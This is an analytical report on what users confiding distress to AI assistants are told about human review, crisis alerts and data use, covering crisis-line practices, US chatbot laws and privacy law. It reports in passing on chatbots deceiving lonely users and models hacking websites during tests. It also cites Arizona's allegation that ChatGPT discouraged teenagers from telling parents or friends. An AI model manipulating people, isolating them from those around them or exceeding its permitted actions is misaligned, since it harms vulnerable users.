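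Samaritans, which runs the best-known helpline in Britain and Ireland, also puts great weight on callers' right to make their own decisions, including about suicide. Its volunteers will normally ask whether a caller wants an ambulance. They may get help without the caller's agreement in limited circumstances, such as when the caller can no longer decide. Samaritans also makes exceptions to confidentiality for matters such as terrorism and child protection.

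OpenAI says it doesn't report self-harm to the police, so its policy is closer to Trans Lifeline's than to 988's. But Trans Lifeline treats its rule as a founding principle and explains it to anyone who asks.

### What callers know and fear

In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41 percent were concerned that contacting 988 would bring the police, and 40 percent that they would be forced to go to hospital. CBS News puts both figures at about one in five, perhaps because it counted only the most worried. Either way, far more people fear these outcomes than the official rate justifies. But the chance is much higher for someone who is actually suicidal than for the average caller. Among callers whom centres classed as at imminent risk, about a quarter received emergency services without agreeing to it.

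Leigh and colleagues surveyed 210 people who had lived through mental-health crises and interviewed 26. They call for an end to active rescue. Trans Lifeline, which campaigns against the practice, helped to fund the study and published it in 2024. About half of the survey respondents were transgender, so we can't use the percentages to estimate what callers in general think.

| Answer | Number | Share |
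|---|---|---|
| Lines should always be open about their use of emergency services | 148 of 210 | 70% |
| Lines should always tell callers when they have sent responders | 146 of 210 | 70% |
| Would not feel comfortable revealing how suicidal or distressed they were if the line could track their location | 54 of 86 past users | 63% |
| Unlikely to contact a line again, or at all | 75 of 210 | 36% |
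| Of those, didn't want to deal with emergency responders | 66 of 75 | 88% |

Several of the callers interviewed hadn't realised when they called that a crisis line might involve the police, and some still didn't know at the time of the interview. One found out when she heard sirens while she was still on the phone. Another wondered whether the line could locate her but was afraid that asking would make her look as if she had something to hide. That fear is a good reason to give people this information without waiting for them to ask.

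Callers who knew about active rescue often adjusted what they said. One always began by denying any danger, "even if I am actively suicidal", while trying to sound distressed enough for the counsellor to stay on the line. Another wanted lines to be upfront about their policies so that people could lie if they needed to. This is a problem for supporters of better notices, because a clear notice can help a suicidal person conceal how much danger they are in. But callers who have learned about active rescue from friends or experience already do this, and the rest don't know the risk they are taking when they call.

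### The case for active rescue

The Lifeline explains in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of* (2024) why it might use interventions that can bring in the police. Research suggests that suicidal people usually remain ambivalent about dying, and someone who calls a suicide-prevention service presumably has some wish to live. Severe distress can also narrow people's thinking until they can't see alternatives, and psychosis, alcohol or drugs can impair their judgement further. On this view, a refusal of help at the worst moment may not be the person's settled decision.

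John Draper of Vibrant said in WHYY's *Social media posts voice concerns over 988 hotline* that when someone can't or won't agree to a safety plan, the hotline can either let the harm happen or do whatever it can to prevent it.

The Lifeline agrees with its critics that police officers can injure or kill people in crisis, that an involuntary intervention can cause trauma and shame, and that the experience can deter people from seeking help again. It also calls the effectiveness of a police response to suicide "questionable".

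Some evidence about 988 as a whole is encouraging. Suicides among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11 percent lower than researchers would have expected without it, or some 4,400 fewer deaths. In the states that used 988 most, the gap was 18 percent. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) acknowledges that these data don't establish that 988 caused the difference. They are even weaker evidence about active rescue, which happens on roughly one call in a hundred. If 988 did save those lives, it may have done so mostly through ordinary conversations.

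The evidence against active rescue has a similar problem. MindSite News' *Social Media Posts Criticize the 988 Suicide Hotline for Calling Police* reports that people sent to psychiatric hospitals involuntarily are more likely to attempt suicide afterwards than those who chose to go. But doctors tend to commit the people they think are in most danger, so we would expect this difference even if hospitalization helped. To settle the matter, we would need to compare people who received active rescue with similar people who didn't, and neither side has that comparison.

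The Lifeline's case is strongest when an attempt is already under way, because a counsellor doesn't need to predict the danger if a caller has swallowed pills and is losing consciousness. Earlier research found that crisis lines did too little in such cases. Researchers who monitored calls in 2003 and 2004 identified 33 suicide attempts in progress. Eight of the callers changed their minds, and the centres sent emergency services to only six. These findings led to the Lifeline's rules on imminent risk.

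Its case is weaker when the counsellor has to predict what someone will do. Drapeau cites a psychiatric paper that calls predictions of imminent suicide illusory, because the risk can change from minute to minute. Prediction is at least as difficult for an AI company that relies on text alone.

An AI company would also struggle to use the argument from ambivalence. Anyone who calls 988 knows that it exists to prevent suicide, so the Lifeline has some reason to think that callers want it to try. Joan opened ChatGPT to soften an email, which implies nothing about what she would want OpenAI to do if she became suicidal. OpenAI therefore has more need to tell her its policy than 988 has to tell its callers.

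### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit that supports people by text message. In 2018 it set up a company, Loris, which sold software to help customer-service staff handle difficult conversations. The nonprofit owned part of Loris and gave it data from crisis conversations, after removing identifying details.

Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022, and many people were appalled. Crisis Text Line replied that it had been open about its use of data, because its first messages to each person linked to its terms, and anyone who kept texting had accepted them. It also stressed that the data were anonymous. Neither reply answered the main objection, that people who text a charity because they want to die don't expect to help a business improve its customer service.

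Within days, Crisis Text Line stopped sharing data with Loris and asked the company to delete the data it had. danah boyd, a technology researcher on the nonprofit's board who had supported the arrangement, wrote publicly that it had been a mistake. The controversy led INTO, an LGBTQ news site, to ask other crisis services about their data-sharing policies.

Leigh and colleagues raise a similar concern about ProtoCall, which runs New Mexico's main 988 line and partnered with an AI company, Lyssn, to develop software that gives counsellors feedback. They couldn't establish how the partnership fitted 988's promise not to share private information without documented consent. The partnership is easier to defend than the Loris arrangement because callers could benefit from better-trained counsellors, and people can reasonably care about what their data is used for as well as whether it identifies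 them.

By that standard, companies that train commercial models on what people confide in a crisis do badly. Crisis Text Line at least presented its terms at the start of the conversation, and it still concluded that it should stop.

### Koko and GPT-3

On Koko, a nonprofit service, people anonymously describe a problem and other users write back with encouragement. In late 2022, Koko let these helpers use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft their replies. Helpers could edit, send or discard each draft.

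Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, described the trial on Twitter in January 2023. About 4,000 people had received AI-assisted messages. They rated these messages higher than ones written by people alone, and response times fell by half. Koko withdrew the feature anyway. Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt empty.

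Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them, and some asked whether an ethics board had approved it. Morris replied that he had worded his account badly, and that the feature was optional and users knew about it while it was running. If so, Koko did give people notice, but he didn't publish a proper study, so it is hard to know how many recipients noticed or understood what they were told.

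Someone who writes to Koko wants to hear from another person, so a machine's part in the reply matters to her decision to use it. Joan already knows that ChatGPT is a machine, so the equivalent surprise for her would be learning that a person had been reading her messages.

### Peer support

Trained peer supporters are people who have been through mental-health problems or addiction and now help others. Under the American *National Practice Guidelines for Peer Supporters*, peer support is voluntary and mutual, and supporters should be honest and make clear what they can and can't offer. Supporters who work for a clinic normally follow its confidentiality rules as well, including HIPAA where it applies, so they should explain, much as a counsellor would, when they might have to share what someone tells them with a colleague.

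Members of self-help groups typically agree to keep what they hear within the group, but no licensing board enforces that promise. It relies on mutual trust, which members have reason to protect because they have all confided something. An AI company doesn't have that reason to keep a user's secrets, though it does have a reputation to protect.

On online forums, people usually protect themselves with a pseudonym because strangers can read what they post. Volunteer moderators may remove a post or reply with a helpline number, but they often don't know who the author is. Forums offer very little confidentiality, yet they may mislead people less than a private chat does, because people can see that their posts are public.

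### What an assistant could borrow

The easiest practice to borrow is asking directly. Before a company routes a message or sends it to a reviewer, its assistant could ask what the user meant, which would clear up some false alarms without anyone reading the chat. Some of Leigh and colleagues' interviewees hated compulsory questions about suicide and felt they were passing a test, so assistants shouldn't ask everyone who mentions a bad day. But asking Joan about an ambiguous remark would be less intrusive than having a stranger read six weeks of her messages.

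When a user asks whether an assistant will call someone, it could also give an accurate version of Trans Lifeline's answer. A short notice like Missouri's, shown in the chat when the conversation becomes personal, would inform people who don't think to ask. Companies could publish how often they intervene, with and without consent, and have a supervisor check afterwards whether a gentler response would have worked. They could let adults record their wishes in advance, as a psychiatric advance directive does. Trusted Contact already does this for one kind of alert. None of these practices requires a human listener during the conversation.

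Active rescue is much harder to transfer to a chatbot. A 988 counsellor can negotiate with the caller, hear her speech slurring, consult a supervisor and check that the ambulance arrived. A chatbot can suggest a safety plan, but it can't take responsibility for deciding that someone has lost the ability to choose. If a company has staff make that decision, they will usually join after the user has typed the alarming message, and will judge a transcript instead of talking to her.

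Peer support depends even more on a human listener. Several of Leigh and colleagues' interviewees wanted to talk to someone who had been through something similar, and complained about counsellors who sounded robotic. Others were tired of soothing anxious counsellors to stop them from calling the police. An assistant might spare Joan that burden, but it has never been through anything like having to get off a train because it thought it was dying.

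## What chatbot and AI-therapy laws require users to be told

The rules for counsellors and crisis lines don't bind AI companies, but American states have been writing laws for chatbots since 2025. Companion-chatbot laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. AI-therapy laws restrict who can offer or advertise therapy by AI. Neither kind does much to make companies tell adults that staff may read a chat or that the company may contact somebody about it.

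*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion-chatbot laws that states had passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. More may follow, since the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

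### Whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot

These laws help Joan only if her assistant fits her state's definition, and lawmakers mostly had products like Replika in mind.

| State | Chatbots the law covers | Does it cover a general assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs, unless people use them only for purposes such as customer service or productivity | Probably |
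| New York | Those designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, unless their main use is efficiency, research or technical help | Unclear |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Any that simulate human conversation and interaction, with some exceptions for business and narrow uses | Very probably |
| Georgia, Hawaii, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | Those with human-like features that sustain a relationship over several interactions | Probably, if the assistant remembers the user |

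California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of what the company built it for. ChatGPT gives human-like answers, can remember earlier conversations, and keeps some people company. The exemption for productivity tools doesn't seem to help OpenAI, because it applies to bots used "only" for such purposes, and Joan uses ChatGPT for much more. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it might cover virtual assistants and even the chatbots on company websites.

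New York's exemption is broader. According to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, it covers any system used "primarily" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT qualifies, since emotional conversations appear to be a small share of how people use general assistants. Whether the law applies also depends partly on whether the chatbot asks unprompted emotional questions. An assistant that only answers what Joan asks might therefore fall outside the law, however much she tells it.

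People can end up talking about their panic attacks to a product that is mostly for work. California's wording ("only") allows for that better than New York's ("primarily").

### Notices that the chatbot is an AI

According to Tobey and colleagues, all 12 laws require providers to disclose clearly that the user is talking to an AI. For adults, though, California's SB 243 requires this notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Hardly anyone who opens ChatGPT would be misled, so OpenAI may never have to give Joan this notice.

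Companies have a reason to show it anyway, because anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) advises companies to comply promptly because of the risk of such claims, perhaps by revising their disclosures.

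New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires providers to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, even if the users already know. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough. It must also be repeated at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. If the law covers ChatGPT, Joan would see the notice each evening when she starts typing, and again only if the conversation lasted three hours.

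Washington's law goes furthest, according to Tobey and colleagues, because it requires providers to stop a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states require this only for minors. Banning this claim seems easier to justify than requiring repeated reminders that the chatbot isn't human, which most people already know, because the ban protects people who sincerely ask and doesn't interrupt anyone else.

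SB 243 requires companies to give one notice about limits, which is that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". Companies don't have to explain why, and the notice doesn't cover what the chatbot can't do for adults.

### Laws that make companies look for suicidal users

All 12 laws require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) gives 988 as an example of such help. To comply, a company has to examine what users type, which is a kind of monitoring. The duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI doesn't include telling them about this monitoring.

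California comes closest to filling this gap because SB 243 requires companies to publish details of their protocol on their websites, though Joan would have to look for the page. The protocol only has to cover how the company keeps its chatbot from producing suicidal content and refers users to crisis services, so the published details could leave out human reviewers and alerts to relatives.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they showed users and what their protocols are. The office will post the data. The reports will contain more than OpenAI now publishes about helpline messages, but the law doesn't require companies to disclose how many chats their staff read or how many users they reported to the police.

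Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to have escalation procedures, not just a crisis line number, for people who show severe or repeated signs of crisis. In Oregon, when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing crisis resources, the company must use clinical best practices to decide what "additional intervention" to make. Tobey and colleagues write that the only other law that refers to clinical practice, even indirectly, is Hawaii's, which requires "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal ideation. But SB 243 has the same requirement.

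Several states also require protocols for other dangers, such as violence, eating disorders or severe emotional crises. These protocols could apply to many people who would never expect a company to intervene. Joan's panic attacks might well count as a severe emotional crisis, depending on how a company interprets the term.

Supporters of SB 243 included Common Sense Media and the American Academy of Pediatrics in California, while an industry coalition led by TechNet opposed it, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. The version the committee considered would have required regular independent audits and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use, but the final law did neither. Companies hold almost all the evidence about how their detection works, so without the audits, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether companies follow their published protocols.

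### California's new rules for children

California has since brought back audits for chatbots that children use, through SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law also contains the clearest requirement to warn users that someone else may learn about their chats. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes it as part of a package of child-safety bills.

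The rules on warnings start on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), if a child's account is linked to a parent's, the company must tell the child that a parent may hear about signs of risk. If the company later finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

- It can notify the parent, provided that this wouldn't put the child in serious danger. It must then tell the child that it is doing so.
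- It can give the child a quick way to connect directly with 988 or a similar helpline.

OpenAI does not currently describe warning teenagers about its alerts to parents. If it keeps these alerts, it will have to warn teenagers in California both beforehand and when it contacts a parent, much as a counsellor would aim to do.

SB 1119 also sets a higher standard for notices than the laws for adults do. Companies must word disclosures so that a child is likely to notice and understand them. By 2028, and every two years after that, they must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. These tests don't measure whether a child understands what happens to the things she tells a chatbot, but they are much better than assuming that a published page has informed her.

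The law requires a company to keep the relevant chats for at least three years once it has notified a parent about an imminent threat, or knows that a child has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations. The company can't delete the account during that time. There are good reasons to preserve this evidence, especially if a family later sues. But the law contains no specific duty to tell the child, so even a child who reads every notice may assume that deleting a chat about self-harm gets rid of it.

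Other parts of SB 1119 restrict the chatbot's behaviour. It must not encourage children to rely on it for emotional support, claim to have feelings, or try to diagnose or treat them unless it is a regulated medical device. By default, a child can use it for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. If companies obey these rules, the chatbot will be less likely to act like a therapist, so children will have less need for a notice saying it isn't one.

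The law also lets companies use children's personal information only to provide a service the child asked for, to protect safety, or to meet legal obligations. As first introduced, an earlier bill from 2025 would have required parents' written consent before a company trained a model on a child's personal information, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The legislature narrowed that bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

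Companies that break SB 1119 face penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm from certain violations can also sue, or their parents can sue on their behalf.

Under SB 1119, companies seem to owe minors fewer notices in the first half of 2027 than they do now, which looks like a drafting mistake. The bill deletes the notices that SB 243 required for users the company knows are minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws usually take effect on 1 January after they pass, but the replacement notices don't start until July. Companies will probably leave their existing reminders in place.

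### AI-therapy laws

AI-therapy laws mostly concern what a company can offer or claim. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first three in 2025. Tobey and colleagues list five more states: Delaware, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) omits Utah and Delaware and adds Colorado.

These lists differ partly because they have different criteria. Utah allows mental-health chatbots and regulates them, so it doesn't belong on a list of bans. Colorado's companion-chatbot law restricts claims to be a health-care provider, dietitian or attorney, which may be why Colorado appears on only one list. Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont appear on both.

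The three original laws work quite differently:

| Law | What decides whether it applies | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada AB 406 | Whether the provider claims that its AI can give professional mental-health care | No such claims | $15,000 per violation |
| Utah HB 452 | Whether the provider claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help manage a mental-health condition | A notice that it is an AI, plus limits on advertising and data sharing | $2,500 per violation |
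| Illinois HB 1806 | Whether someone offers services to diagnose, treat or improve mental health | A licensed professional must conduct them | $10,000 per violation |

A provider of a general assistant can comply with Nevada's law by making no claims about therapy. This protects people from false advertising, but someone like Joan, who never saw an advertisement for therapy, learns nothing new from it.

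Utah's definition could reach further, because it also depends on what a reasonable person would believe. To be covered, a chatbot has to hold conversations similar to confidential talks with a therapist, and by her sixth week Joan's chat looks like one. But a court might find that a reasonable person knows ChatGPT is a general tool. If the law applied, the provider would have to tell Joan that the chatbot was an AI before she first used it, again after any break of more than seven days, and whenever she asked. The provider generally couldn't sell or share what she typed, or use it to target advertising at her.

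Utah also gives companies an incentive to explain a chatbot's limits. A provider can gain a legal defence by adopting and following a detailed written policy, which must include ensuring that users understand what the chatbot is for and what it can't do. This explanation is closer to informed consent than a daily reminder is, but only providers that want the defence have to give it.

Illinois's law has the broadest wording of the three. Joan's assistant might well "improve" her mental health if it helped her through a panic attack, and no licensed professional is involved. But the law exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, and OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT as a therapist. A court would probably hesitate to read the law as covering every comforting reply, because that would outlaw much of what general assistants do.

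The Illinois law does require consent, but from therapists' clients rather than chatbot users. A therapist who wants to use AI to record or transcribe a session must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and why, and then get the client's agreement. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreeing.

### California's vetoed AI-therapy bill

California nearly adopted the same standard with SB 903, which would have banned anyone from advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the bill's sponsors as associations of psychologists, marriage and family therapists, and behavioural-health providers. The board supported the bill on the condition that the legislature amend it. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903 and the two companion-chatbot laws, argued in a press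 release that AI can be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself".

The bill defined consent as an express, informed and voluntary agreement that the person can revoke. Accepting broad terms of use or closing a pop-up would not have counted, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026). In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, this was an attempt to require authorisation rather than just a click.

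SB 903's consent requirement would have applied when a provider wanted to use AI to record or transcribe therapy, or to screen people who might need it. The bill defined psychotherapy as a service to diagnose or treat a mental-health disorder, and it excluded general wellness guidance. A patient whose therapist used AI to take notes would have had to give proper consent, but Joan, who has no therapist and tells an AI everything, would still have agreed only to OpenAI's terms.

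SB 903 would also have prohibited AI from detecting a patient's emotions or mental state in therapy unless a licensed professional reviewed the result. California already requires companion chatbots to respond when users express suicidal thoughts, with no professional involved. Lawmakers can reasonably want a fast response in a crisis and careful judgement in treatment. But a person without a therapist gets a less careful assessment than a therapy patient would, and a weaker form of consent.

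The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Both votes were far above the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but California's legislature rarely overrides one.

### Federal bills and the threat to state laws

A federal law could set the same notices nationwide, or it could override the ones that states require. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors. As introduced, it would also require a chatbot to tell users at the start of each conversation, and every 30 minutes, that it is not human. The chatbot would have to say, too, that it doesn't provide psychological services and that users should consult a licensed professional. ChatGPT would have to tell Joan plainly about one of its limits, though she might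 stop reading the notice after the first hour.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The order also told the advisers not to propose overriding state child-safety protections, so SB 1119 would probably be safer from the federal law than the notice rules for adults.

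AI executives sided with the president in late September 2026, when they met him to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Companies fairly complain that 12 definitions and 12 sets of reminders are hard to follow. A single federal notice could solve that problem, but self-regulation would leave each company to decide what its users need to know, which is roughly what happened before 2025.

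### Rules in Europe and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act resembles California's rule for adults. Providers must design AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, no later than their first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

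The EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving some providers more time to meet one part of it, the marking of AI-generated content. The proposal did not change the start date for the requirement to tell people they are talking to an AI.

Article 50 also requires anyone who uses an emotion-recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The Act defines such systems as ones that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as someone's face or voice. Software that looks for despair in typed words generally falls outside this definition, so a European user in Joan's position could have no right under this rule to know that a chatbot is inferring her mood from her messages.

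China's internet regulator proposed far more interventionist rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Children and older people would have to name such a contact when they registered. Companies would also need separate consent before training models on users' interactions.

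Under these draft rules, the state would require companies to leave users very little confidentiality in a crisis. But a user who has to name an emergency contact at sign-up learns that the company may call someone, and separate consent for training is more than Joan gets from OpenAI. Britain and Australia have so far dealt with chatbots mainly through online-safety rules on harmful content and children's access.

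### The notices that adults don't get

The next table lists what the main laws require providers to tell chatbot users. For Washington, Oregon and Colorado, "none reported" means that Tobey and colleagues' comparison mentions no such requirement. These lawyers summarised 12 laws in a short article, so they could have missed a minor clause, but they are unlikely to have missed a duty to warn every user about human review.

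| Law | That it is an AI | Its limits | How the company uses data | That staff may read chats | That others may be alerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | If a reasonable person would be misled | Only that it may not suit some minors | No | No | No |
| California SB 1119 (children, from July 2027) | Yes, repeatedly | No specific notice | A summary on the company's website | No | Yes, if a parent's account is linked |
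| New York | Yes, daily and every three hours | No | No | No | No |
| Washington | Yes | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Oregon | Yes | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Colorado | Yes | None reported, but it can't pose as certain professionals | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Utah HB 452 | Yes | Only as part of an optional legal defence | Advertisements need labels | No | No |
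| Illinois HB 1806 | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Unless it is obvious | No | No | No | No |

None of these laws seems to require telling users about human review, even when the users are children. The only requirement to tell users about alerts to other people covers children with linked accounts. Pending state bills may not change this. The Future of Privacy Forum sorts them by 19 kinds of provision, including regular disclosures, limits on training and responses to harm, but has no separate category for telling users about human review or alerts.

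These laws also rarely require notices about data use, but general privacy law already requires companies to describe much of that in their policies. The lack of required notices about safety interventions is harder to justify, because the same laws push companies to intervene more. The most likely explanation is that legislators were responding to cases in which a chatbot deceived a lonely person or failed to recognize that someone was suicidal. The companies in those cases did too little, so legislators had no particular reason to consider what users should know when a company does intervene.

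## What privacy, evidence and medical-device law adds

Older laws on health records, deceptive business practices, court evidence and medical devices also affect what happens when someone confides in an assistant. Most of them apply based on who holds the information or what a company says its product is for. As a result, the same sentence about a panic attack can have strong legal protection in one setting and very little in another.

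### When HIPAA applies

HIPAA binds health-care providers and insurers, which it calls "covered entities", and their contractors, which it calls "business associates". Nobody else has to comply, however sensitive the information they hold. Even a psychologist is a covered entity only if she exchanges certain information electronically, such as insurance claims, according to HHS, the US health department.

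| Where Joan describes her panic attacks | Does HIPAA apply? |
|---|---|
| To a psychologist who bills her insurer electronically | Yes |
| To a chatbot that her clinic provides | Yes, and the company that runs it for the clinic is a business associate |
| To ChatGPT, on her own account | No |
| To ChatGPT, after connecting her medical records | No, though her clinic must still protect its own copy of the records |

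The last row follows from HHS guidance on health apps. Records lose HIPAA's protection once they reach an app that the patient chose for herself, and the clinic generally can't refuse to send them over concerns about how the app will use them.

OpenAI sells clinics and clinicians separate versions of ChatGPT that support HIPAA compliance. It does not offer a business associate agreement for its consumer feature for connecting medical records, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. A patient could get much the same answer from both products but have very different rights over what she typed into each.

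OpenAI also seems to have weakened its promises about the consumer feature. In early November 2026, that help page stated that OpenAI did not train its foundation models on conversations that used connected records, whatever the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, excludes only the records themselves from training. OpenAI may now train on conversations that refer to them, unless the user has opted out.

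In January, Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), had warned that this could happen. In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), she said that only OpenAI's own promises bound the company and that it could change its terms at any time. This is slightly too pessimistic, because American regulators can punish a company for breaking its promises, and a few states go further.

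### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. This power works best when a company has said something false. Deception is much harder to show when a company never promised confidentiality, although leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive.

For health data outside HIPAA, the FTC also has the more specific *Health Breach Notification Rule*, amended in 2024. It requires vendors of personal health records to notify the people affected, the FTC and sometimes the media of a breach. Disclosing someone's health information without her authorisation counts as a breach, even if no one hacked the company. In its first case under the rule, the FTC accused GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts, of sending information about users' medications and conditions to advertising platforms such as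 Facebook and Google after promising not to. GoodRx paid $1.5 million, and the maker of Premom, an ovulation-tracking app, paid $100,000 over similar accusations.

The FTC has also written that "buried disclosures in lengthy privacy policies" don't give people a meaningful choice about sharing their data, which sets a much higher standard than clicking "agree".

It is unclear whether the rule covers an ordinary chat. It applies to electronic records of health information that can draw on several sources and exist mainly for the individual's use. *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps*, from the law firm Carlton Fields, quotes a definition of health services that includes online tools for tracking sleep or mental health. According to another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the rule covers an app that records people's mental states and could sync with a sleep monitor, even if the user never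 connects one. ChatGPT's feature for medical records fits the rule's description well, but a chat that began with an email to a manager fits it badly.

Even if the rule covered Joan's chat, it would mainly restrict sharing with outsiders. The FTC treats a company's own processing as authorised when it matches what the company has disclosed and what people reasonably expect. It would probably be a breach if OpenAI gave an advertiser her account of the train, but probably not if OpenAI's own staff read it, unless a court decided that users don't reasonably expect human readers.

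In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots. The seven include OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent company, but not Anthropic. The FTC asked how the companies tell users about data collection and how they use or share what people reveal in conversation. The answers could fill many of the gaps in the public evidence. But the inquiry is a study, mainly about children, and has no specific law-enforcement purpose. DLA Piper (2025) warns that such studies often take years to produce a report.

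The FTC has since begun an investigation that could lead to a lawsuit. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas mainly concern security incidents, such as models hacking websites during tests, but also cover marketing materials and documents on privacy policies.

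Eight states sued OpenAI on the same day under their own consumer-protection laws. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI says it has built in protections for children. If Arizona wins on this point, companies may be held responsible for how their chatbots invite people to confide, as well as for what their policies say.

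### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health data that HIPAA doesn't. A company needs a person's consent to collect or use this data unless doing so is necessary, and separate consent to share it unless sharing is necessary. Selling the data requires the person's signed authorisation, as IAPP's *Washington's My Health, My Data Act* explains. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The law protects Washington residents and anyone else whose data a company collects there, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, and people can sue over violations.

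The law also covers some inferences. *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2025) gives the example of a retailer that used shopping records to score how likely customers were to be pregnant. The score was health data, even though the shopping records weren't. Information that a company stores but never uses to infer someone's health isn't health data.

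If Joan lived in Seattle, her description of panic attacks would very likely count as health data, and her complaints about her manager wouldn't. But if a safety system scans those complaints for signs that she is suicidal, the resulting conclusion about her mental health could arguably be health data itself.

The company wouldn't need her consent to answer her, since it can't provide the service she asked for without processing her words. Training a future model on those words is much harder to justify as necessary for her conversation, so it would presumably require consent, unless the company first made the data impossible to link to her. A training setting that is on by default looks like weak evidence of consent under this law, though a court would have to decide.

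Companies have responded with special notices. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* covers ordinary personal use of Claude and says the company collects information users provide about their symptoms and diagnoses. It lists improving the company's services as a purpose, but only with data "in an aggregated form". The policy doesn't explain how this fits with training on individual chats. OpenAI's health notice names the Washington law and a similar one in Nevada, but covers only the feature for connecting medical records. Joan never used that feature, so the notice doesn't cover her chat, although the law may still apply to it.

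### Europe's test for health data

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids organisations to process health data unless a listed exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, a clear statement agreeing to a specific purpose, which the person must be able to withdraw as easily as she gave it. Others cover medical care by professionals with a duty of secrecy, emergencies in which the person can't consent, and information she has obviously made public. None of these other exceptions fits a private chat with a general assistant very well, so explicit consent is usually the most plausible ground.

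The harder question is whether a chat about sadness is health data at all. The GDPR defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. Here is how that definition might apply to things people type:

| Message | Health data under the GDPR? |
|---|---|
| "My manager is impossible" | Probably not |
| "I've been sad since my father died" | Unclear, because grief is a mental state but not normally an illness |
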